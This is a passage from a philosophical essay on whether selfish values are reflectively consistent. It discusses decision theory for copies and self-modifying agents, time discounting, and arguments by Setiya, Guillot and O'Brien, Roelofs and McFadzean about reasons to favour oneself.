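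Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation settles every choice and the earlier self never has to trust a later one. They also study a version of UDT that chooses one response at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and then chooses again, knowing this is the second time. It gets $10 if it chooses green both times, $5 if it chooses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red and get $5 instead of $10.

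They prove that this version doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself either, given assumptions that rule out such traps. Their most detailed proof assumes that each rewrite can change only one response and that the agent knows how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. They compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you have found it. They present all of these results as mathematical sketches.

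None of this shows that a selfish agent would remain selfish. In the theorems, every decision maximises the expected value of one utility, *u*, using the same prior probabilities. The two copies in Dai's case share U(*w*, *i*), but each fills in a different *i*, so they maximise different quantities. To use the theorems, the egoist would have to turn his values into an ordinary function of the world, for example by adding a description of himself or by averaging over everyone he might be.

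### When "now" moves

Dai's general claim looks too strong if it includes values about "now". In *Indexical utility*, Spohn (2024) explains how a person's preferences about dated events can change while his indexical values stay the same. Suppose someone always assigns a utility of 10 to getting $100 in a week and 11 to getting it in six days. On 1 November, getting $100 on 8 November has a utility of 10 for him, and a day later it has a utility of 11, even though he hasn't changed his mind about money or waiting.

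Such changes need not make his earlier and later selves disagree. Suppose he discounts money by 10 per cent for each day he has to wait, and can have $100 on 11 November or $120 on 12 November. On 11 November, the $120 is worth 0.9 × $120 = $108 to him, so he prefers to wait. On any earlier day, he discounts both sums by the same further factor, so he still prefers the $120.

Suppose he divides each sum by one plus the number of days until he gets it, a form of hyperbolic discounting. On 1 November, the $100 is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, and the $120 is worth 120/12 = 10, so he plans to wait. On 11 November, the $100 is worth 100 and the $120 only 60, so he takes the smaller sum, though on 1 November he would have wanted to stop himself from doing so.

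Discounting at a constant rate, as in the first case, is called exponential. Economists often defend it because it prevents such reversals. Spohn gives another argument for it, based on uncertainty about today's date, but the argument works only if this uncertainty does not affect the discount rate. He is unsure whether it adds much to the older arguments.

Copies have no equivalent of a constant discount rate that would let each stay partial to itself. Suppose a copy can keep 1 unit of pleasure or give *k* units to the other copy, and it counts the other's pleasure at *s* times its own. Before the copying, the egoist wants the gift made whenever *k* is more than 1. The copy gives only if *k* is more than 1/*s*. If *s* is 0.4, the egoist and the copy disagree about every gift between 1 and 2.5 units. They agree about every gift only when *s* is 1, and the copy then no longer favours itself.

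Kosoy has compared selfishness between copies to hyperbolic discounting. She regards both as disagreements between versions of one agent, which a rational agent should be able to settle through a kind of internal negotiation. In her view, it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about your copies, so failing to do so is irrational. The arithmetic supports making the commitment, at least for an egoist who expects to be either copy. But it doesn't show that a copy that never made the commitment is mistaken to keep the pleasure.

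Someone else suggested that every copy should follow the interests of the original. This would remove the disagreement if the egoist also cared only about his original body. A chooser that did not know which copy it was would give, because giving has an even chance of bringing the original 2 units, while keeping has an even chance of bringing it 1. But a new copy that knew it was not the original would be devoted to someone else, like the helper that robot N built.

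### Is selfishness the problem, or updating?

One reply to Dai is that values without indexicals aren't reflectively consistent either if the agent updates. Suppose Omega flips a coin. On heads, it asks a paperclip agent for 100 paperclips. On tails, it makes 10,000 paperclips if the agent would have handed over the 100 on heads. Before the flip, the agent would want to commit to handing them over, but an agent that updates refuses once it sees heads. This inconsistency comes from updating, since the agent has no selfish values.

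The table compares four agents in the two cases, with payoffs in paperclips for the agents that want paperclips. Here, an agent that doesn't update also ignores which copy it is, and makes the choice it would have wanted before the copying.

| | Dai's copy choice | Omega, after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wants paperclips, updates | gives 2 | refuses |
| Wants paperclips, doesn't update | gives 2 | pays |
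| Selfish, updates | keeps 1 | refuses |
| Selfish, doesn't update | gives 2 | pays |

Every agent that updates refuses in counterfactual mugging, so that case is poor evidence against selfishness in particular. The copy choice is better evidence, because the paperclip agent gives whether or not it updates. A selfish agent can avoid both conflicts by not updating, but then it treats its copies alike even when it knows which one it is. It is still selfish towards everyone else if it cared only about its own successors to begin with.

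### Why should the later self agree?

Other replies accept that a selfish agent can disagree with its earlier self but deny that this is a fault in its values. On one view, the agent has only missed a chance to bind itself. In one version of this argument, a man must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100, and the left is free but may contain a bomb. A predictor simulated the man seeing a bomb on the left, and put a real bomb there only if the simulated man took the right box.

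The man sees a bomb on the left and cannot tell whether he is the simulation. If he is, he will stop existing as soon as he chooses, so a selfish man thinks his choice makes no difference to him. If he is real, the left box will burn him. So he takes the right box. But before opening his eyes, he would have wanted to bind himself to take the left box, because a reliable predictor would then have put no bomb there and he would have saved $100.

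One commenter concluded that the man's only failure was not making the commitment. The reply was that he hasn't made one, and that taking the right box seems rational given his selfish values. A critic would have to show that the values themselves are wrong. He might now adopt a fixed utility function that favours only people who have seen what he has seen. But he would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way, and he might be unable to make the change last without the technology to rewrite himself.

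A more radical reply rejects the demand that preferences agree over time. Someone who cares only about the real world can say that he had a reason to commit to paying before Omega's coin toss and has a reason to refuse after it, since paying would then mean acting as if he cared about a world he knows doesn't exist. He can add that no independent principle requires his preferences before and after the toss to match.

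This position can lose the agent money. Suppose Omega flips a coin, asks for $100 however it lands, and afterwards pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays gets $9,900 for certain, and one that always refuses gets nothing. But once the agent has seen the coin, paying doesn't affect whether it gets the $10,000, because that depends on what it would have done had the coin landed the other way. This is the same dilemma the copies faced, except that the other player is a version of the agent that might have existed.

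Critics also find it odd that someone who cares only about the real world would want to overrule his later self, who knows more about that world. Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, considers how to choose when one expects one's own utilities to change, and argues that neither of two standard approaches is adequate in general. The first is to choose the strategy that is best by one's present values. The second, called sophisticated choice, is to predict what one's later self will do and plan around it. In Dai's case, an egoist following the first approach would plan on giving. Following the second, he would expect his successor to keep the pleasure, and would sacrifice up to half a unit for a way to prevent that.

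The oddity is much smaller in the copy case. The egoist may already know everything that will happen in both rooms, and the chooser learns only which copy it is. The egoist wants to overrule the chooser because they want different things, as Ann and Ben did with their loaf. Nobody calls Ben inconsistent for not wanting what Ann wants, so anyone who calls the chooser inconsistent has to explain why it matters that the chooser was once the egoist.

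## Does being oneself give a reason to favour oneself?

Ann and Ben each want the loaf because their values favour whoever holds them, and because each brain is connected to its own stomach and hands. This explains why they are selfish, but even a full account of how Ben's brain picks out Ben would leave open whether he has any good reason to put himself first.

Explaining an attitude can undermine it. A man who believes that his village is the finest in the world may realise that he would have believed this of any village he had grown up in. His upbringing would have given him the belief whether or not it was true, so he should hold it less firmly. But if he was only fond of the village, and never thought it better than the others, he has no such belief to revise. Ann's selfishness could be like the man's belief or like his fondness. If she believes that her hunger is more important than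 Ben's from everybody's point of view, it should worry her that she would have believed the same about Ben's hunger had she been Ben. If she simply wants to eat, she has no such belief to revise, and she already knew that Ben wants to eat too.

The explanation doesn't support her preference either, since even a robot that adds up everyone's charge has an entry for itself. Any reason for Ann to favour herself would have to come from something else. Some philosophers think it comes from what thinking of someone as "me" involves.

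### Why care about the person you know first-hand?

In a drug trial, one person gets the drug and nine get a placebo. Halfway through, the scientists discover that whoever took the drug will very probably become paralysed. Ann, one of the ten, feels sorry for that person, and then learns that she is that person. Her reaction is now very different, although the number of people facing paralysis is the same. *Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien 2023) uses this case to discuss an argument from Kieran Setiya's paper *Selfish Reasons* (2015). Setiya asks whether Ann has a new reason to care.

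Setiya considers the claim that Ann has a reason to favour herself, and that this reason depends only on her thinking of the victim as herself and on her own well-being. According to Guillot and O'Brien, his case against this claim rests on two premises. The first is that Ann can think of someone as "me" because she has immediate knowledge of that person. She knows what she believes, how her limbs are placed and what she is doing without inferring it, hearing it from others or working out whom it is about. The second premise, which Setiya calls Harmony, is that when a relation enables a person to think about a thing, it must also explain what those thoughts make it rational to do. For example, the thought "here is my glass" depends on the glass being nearby, which is also why the thought makes it rational to reach out.

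If both premises are true, Ann's special reason would have to come from her immediate knowledge of the victim. Setiya asks, "Why care so much about the one you know first-hand", and finds no answer. Suppose a cable gave Ann equally direct knowledge of a stranger's beliefs and posture. That alone would hardly be a reason to put his welfare before other people's.

Setiya denies that "because she is me" gives Ann a reason to care about herself, but he thinks she has the same reason as everyone else to care about her, which is that she is human. He also thinks that a person's humanity is enough to make loving her reasonable, and that love usually involves disproportionate concern. So Ann may love herself, as she may love anyone.

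The argument depends heavily on Harmony. The philosopher John Campbell treats "I" as an exception to principles like it, because the rule that "I" refers to whoever uses it doesn't explain what people do with their "I" thoughts. Guillot and O'Brien accept a version of Harmony anyway, since they hope to find a source of self-concern in first-person thought. An egoist could reject Harmony. A father who spots his daughter across a playground can think about her because he sees her, but his reason for caring about her is that he is her father. Likewise, Ann's reason could be that she is the person who took the drug, and the thought "it was me" would only be how she found out.

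The philosopher Derek Parfit devised cases that count against this reply. Moore and Gottlieb outline two of them in *Never forget where you came from*. In the Branch Line, Ann has a copy who is not Ann, but she has as much reason for special concern for the copy as for her own future self. In the Combined Spectrum, it is an empty question whether some future person will be Ann. Parfit concludes that identity is not what makes special concern rational.

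Parfit's first case is persuasive only to someone who already shares his verdict, since a person about to die may find little comfort in the survival of a copy. The second shows that identity can be indeterminate, but so can parenthood, and parents still have reasons to look after their children. Still, the cases make it harder to treat "she will be me" as a reason that needs no support, because the egoist has to say why identity should matter when a copy has the same memories and character.

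### Does anyone who values things have to value herself?

Guillot and O'Brien reply to Setiya that knowledge is only part of how a person relates to herself. She also acts, and when she acts, the individual she directly changes is herself. Setiya had considered this and thought it gave a person only an instrumental reason for self-concern, since she needs to be able to function to get anything done.

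They answer that an agent is not normally her own tool. A woman with one paralysed hand might pick it up with the other and use it to press the keys of a keyboard. She is then using the paralysed hand as a tool, whereas she simply moves the other hand. To value something as a tool is to think it would be useful for doing something. Someone deciding whether to phone a friend doesn't ask whether to do it with herself or with somebody else.

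They build a positive argument on this. When Ann values a spoon, she thinks it useful for stirring soup. She chooses the end and judges the spoon useful for it, so she is not herself one of the useful objects. They claim that whoever has this role has a special kind of value, whatever else matters. They conclude that Ann cannot value even a spoon without being committed to valuing herself, and not merely as a means.

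The argument depends mostly on the claim about special value, which Guillot and O'Brien acknowledge that other philosophers dispute. They argue that valuing presupposes this claim, and say it would be absurd for an Olympic winner to value her gold medal but have no faith in the judges. This seems right about the judges' discernment, but she can trust that without minding whether one of them breaks a leg on the way home. Similarly, Ann has to rely on her own judgement to decide anything, but relying on it is different from minding whether she will be paralysed. A dying woman relies on her judgement when she writes her will, even though it is for a time when she won't exist.

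Another difficulty is that Ben chooses ends too. If choosing ends gives a person value, Ann seems to have as much reason to value Ben as herself. Guillot and O'Brien accept that everyone has a reason to value every reasoner, but think each person also has a separate reason to value her own role. They argue that any reason, even one about humanity in general, can guide Ann only if she herself takes it as a reason. This is true, but it doesn't clearly give her a reason about herself, because what she takes as a reason can be about something else.

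Guillot and O'Brien draw a parallel with "now". An agent can act only in the present, so the present matters to her in a special way. She can foresee that future events will one day be present, so they matter in her plans too. This would explain why Ann dreads a paralysis that hasn't started. It explains less well why someone would dread pain she could do nothing about. They set pain aside, because a person's own pain may move her without any thought about "me".

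They have a stronger case against Setiya's alternative, self-love. On his account love is optional, and some deeply depressed people do not love themselves. Yet even a man who hates himself would react differently to the news that he took the drug than to the news that somebody else did. If so, self-love cannot fully explain his reaction. Whether he has reason to react this way is a separate question.

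Even if their argument succeeds, it doesn't justify selfishness, and they don't claim that it does. They follow Richard Wollheim, who held that my future matters to me in a way that yours doesn't, but need not matter more. He compared this to insuring my own house against fire, which doesn't show that, if there were a fire, I would rather yours burned down. A resistance fighter can care about her future as hers and still sacrifice her life for what she thinks is right.

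But selfish agents have to choose between their own interests and other people's. If both houses are burning and there is only one fire engine, it doesn't help to know that the two owners' concerns differ in kind. To choose between (10, 0) and (6, 6), Robot N needs a weight for S's charge relative to its own. Guillot and O'Brien believe their account implies that people have first-personal reasons to care about their own well-being, but they leave the details to later work. Ann would need to know how much those reasons weigh before she could use them to decide whether to share the loaf.

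### Agents who think only of "us"

Guillot and O'Brien think self-concern is part of living as a self-conscious rational agent. One way to test this is to look for a rational agent who lacks self-concern. *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* (Roelofs, 2017) describes "moderately selfless agents", who reason with "we" and have no knowledge that they would express with "I".

In the example, a couple called Alfie and Bettie live about a hundred years from now and have implants connecting their brains. Each can move the other's body without first deciding how to, just as people move their own arms. Each automatically has the gist of the other's evidence and can correct the other's beliefs without speaking. Suppose Bettie thinks "we don't need bread", and Alfie's judgement corrects this to "we do need bread". Bettie concludes that Alfie's body should fetch it, and this makes him walk towards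 the bread aisle. They can do all this without either needing to know which of the two he or she is.

An agent with special reasons to promote its own welfare would need to know which welfare was its own. Roelofs replies that close relationships reduce the difference between one's reasons to help oneself and to help the other person. In an extreme case, these reasons would be equally strong. The two people would also have to agree to give up the protections people normally have against each other, such as the right not to have their major interests sacrificed for a greater good. Roelofs is unsure whether humans could have such a relationship.

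Now suppose Alfie and Bettie learn that one of them took the drug in the trial. They would be horrified that it was one of "us". If they then learned that it was Alfie's body, they would know which body was going to need a wheelchair, but unlike Ann, neither would have a further reason to care. If Alfie and Bettie are possible, a rational agent doesn't need a special concern for the individual it is.

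Guillot and O'Brien could answer that Alfie and Bettie still value the source of their decisions, which is now a pair. That answer would preserve much of their argument, but it would also show that being a source of decisions does not make a person partial to one body.

Carol Rovane's view suggests another possible answer. She holds that an agent is a single point of view from which reasoning and action proceed, so Alfie and Bettie would have become one agent with two bodies, and their "we" would really be an "I". The example would then contain no selfless agent, only an unusual one that cares about itself. Roelofs thinks that the couple and its two members could all be agents. The implants would probably be slower than the connections within each brain, so Alfie might jump to a mistaken conclusion while Bettie was still checking. Two brains that can disagree in this way look like two agents,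 although this reply would be weaker if the implants were faster.

Roelofs also allows that every rational agent may need some non-conceptual representation of itself, and may need to understand what "I" means. Roelofs claims only that the agent need not know truths about itself that it would express with "I". A story about two artificial agents, Alphex and Betex, illustrates the difference. Neither has ever known which of the two it is. Each promises that, if it is Betex, it will honour promises that Alphex makes on its behalf. Alphex's promise is empty, because Alphex is not Betex, but neither agent knows which of them made the empty promise. Roelofs suggests that Betex's promise would have at least partial force, and that repeated rounds could build up a full commitment. To make the promise, each agent has to understand the question "am I Betex?", even though it cannot answer it.

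Such agents may exist. Surgeons sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, and some philosophers think the patient then has two minds. Roelofs thinks these two minds may be moderately selfless agents, because each mind's self-knowledge is all about the patient as a whole.

### A change of labels

*Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism* (McFadzean, 2025) argues that egoism is incoherent. If it were, there would be no point in looking for a reason to favour oneself. A reader's study notes, in *Axionic Papers*, summarise the argument and credit ChatGPT 5.2 as co-author. Their writer calls them interpretations and refers readers elsewhere for the authoritative version, so the details below may not match the paper exactly.

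*From Parfit to Invariance* (2025) presents the argument as a step beyond Parfit, who weakened the case for egoism but left room for special self-concern without strict identity. McFadzean considers an agent whose model of the world contains two entities, *a* and *b*, that differ in no respect except that one of them has the label "me". Swapping their names leaves all the model's predictions unchanged. If π is such a swap, *h* is a history of the world and V gives its value, then a coherent agent must satisfy

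$$V(h) = V(\pi \cdot h)$$

Suppose the agent values only its own survival, and *a* alone survives. The history is then worth 1 if "me" is attached to *a* and 0 if it is attached to *b*. No physical fact differs between the two cases, so McFadzean concludes that the agent is valuing its own labels.

This is a problem for an ordinary function U(*w*) whose definition contains the word "I". If the candidates for "I" are exactly alike, as the two patterns on the grid are, nothing in *w* can determine which one the word refers to. A designer therefore can't make U(*w*) selfish by using "I" in its definition.

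The function U(*w*, *i*) takes the marked individual, *i*, as an argument, so a consistent change of names must rename *i* too. The table covers the case where one of two identical robots survives and *i* is the robot doing the valuing.

| Description | Survivor | *i* | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | A | A | 1 |
| Names swapped everywhere | B | B | 1 |
| Names swapped for the survivor only | B | A | 0 |

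The second row describes the same situation as the first and has the same utility. The proof in the study notes depends on a change like the one in the third row, where the survivor gets a new name but the valuation still favours the old one. Under the new names, "A" is the robot that used to be called B, so the third row gives the world's utility for the other robot. The two robots' different valuations are no more incoherent than Ann and Ben wanting different people to be fed.

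The wiring of the robot that runs the function determines which robot *i* is, so renaming the robots doesn't change this. A robot that can't tell which entry in its model stands for itself is in the same position as Lingens in the library. If it gives each possibility a probability of one half, a world with one survivor is worth 0.5 to it, whichever robot survives. It has no reason yet to prefer A's survival to B's, but it still cares whether it is A or B.

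McFadzean compares "me" to the origin of a coordinate system, which physicists choose for convenience and which no law of physics should depend on. The comparison suits a function that favours column 10 of the grid, but not one that favours whatever contains it. Moving the origin might change the positions of a lamp and a detector from 3 and 5 metres to 13 and 15, but they will still be 2 metres apart. A selfish utility function depends on a relation of this kind, between the agent that holds it and the individual who benefits.

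McFadzean (2025), in *Against the Recovery of Egoism*, considers several ways of fixing what "me" refers to. One is causal continuity, on which I am whoever my present thoughts and body lead to. He objects that after a branching there are two such people, and continuity gives no reason to favour one over the other. This is a problem for an egoist about to enter a copying machine. The egoist could care about both successors. McFadzean would count this as giving up egoism, but a man who cares only about his two successors will still take Ben's loaf.

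Another proposal is that the agent value only whoever runs on a particular physical body. If only one individual does, there are no two equal candidates to swap, so the theorem doesn't apply. McFadzean objects that such values are brittle, because the agent might later discover another individual that fits equally well. *From Parfit to Invariance* raises the same objection to any definition of "me" that happens to have a single match. The objection is a fair warning to designers, but a preference can be coherent even if it depends on a contingent fact, as a mother's concern for her only child does.

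McFadzean also says that an agent can't dismiss duplicates as far-fetched if its best model gives them any probability. But if Ann thinks there is one chance in a million that she has an exact duplicate, his principle would restrict only how she values the worlds that contain the duplicate.

To rule out U(*w*, *i*) altogether, he would need the stronger principle that values may depend only on the world, not on who one is in it. A selfish person rejects this principle, and Lewis's gods give her some grounds for doing so. They know everything about their world except which of them they are, yet each can coherently want to be the one with the manna.

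The stronger principle wouldn't make anyone generous either. McFadzean points out that a paperclip maximiser satisfies it, and Ann could satisfy it by wanting the loaf to go to whoever is tallest. The part of his argument that survives concerns justification. He says an agent who fixes "me" on one of two equal candidates does so arbitrarily. If this is a question about reference, the wiring answers it by determining which robot the function is about. But the wiring doesn't give that robot a reason to count its own charge for more than the other robot's, and the other robot has its own wiring too.
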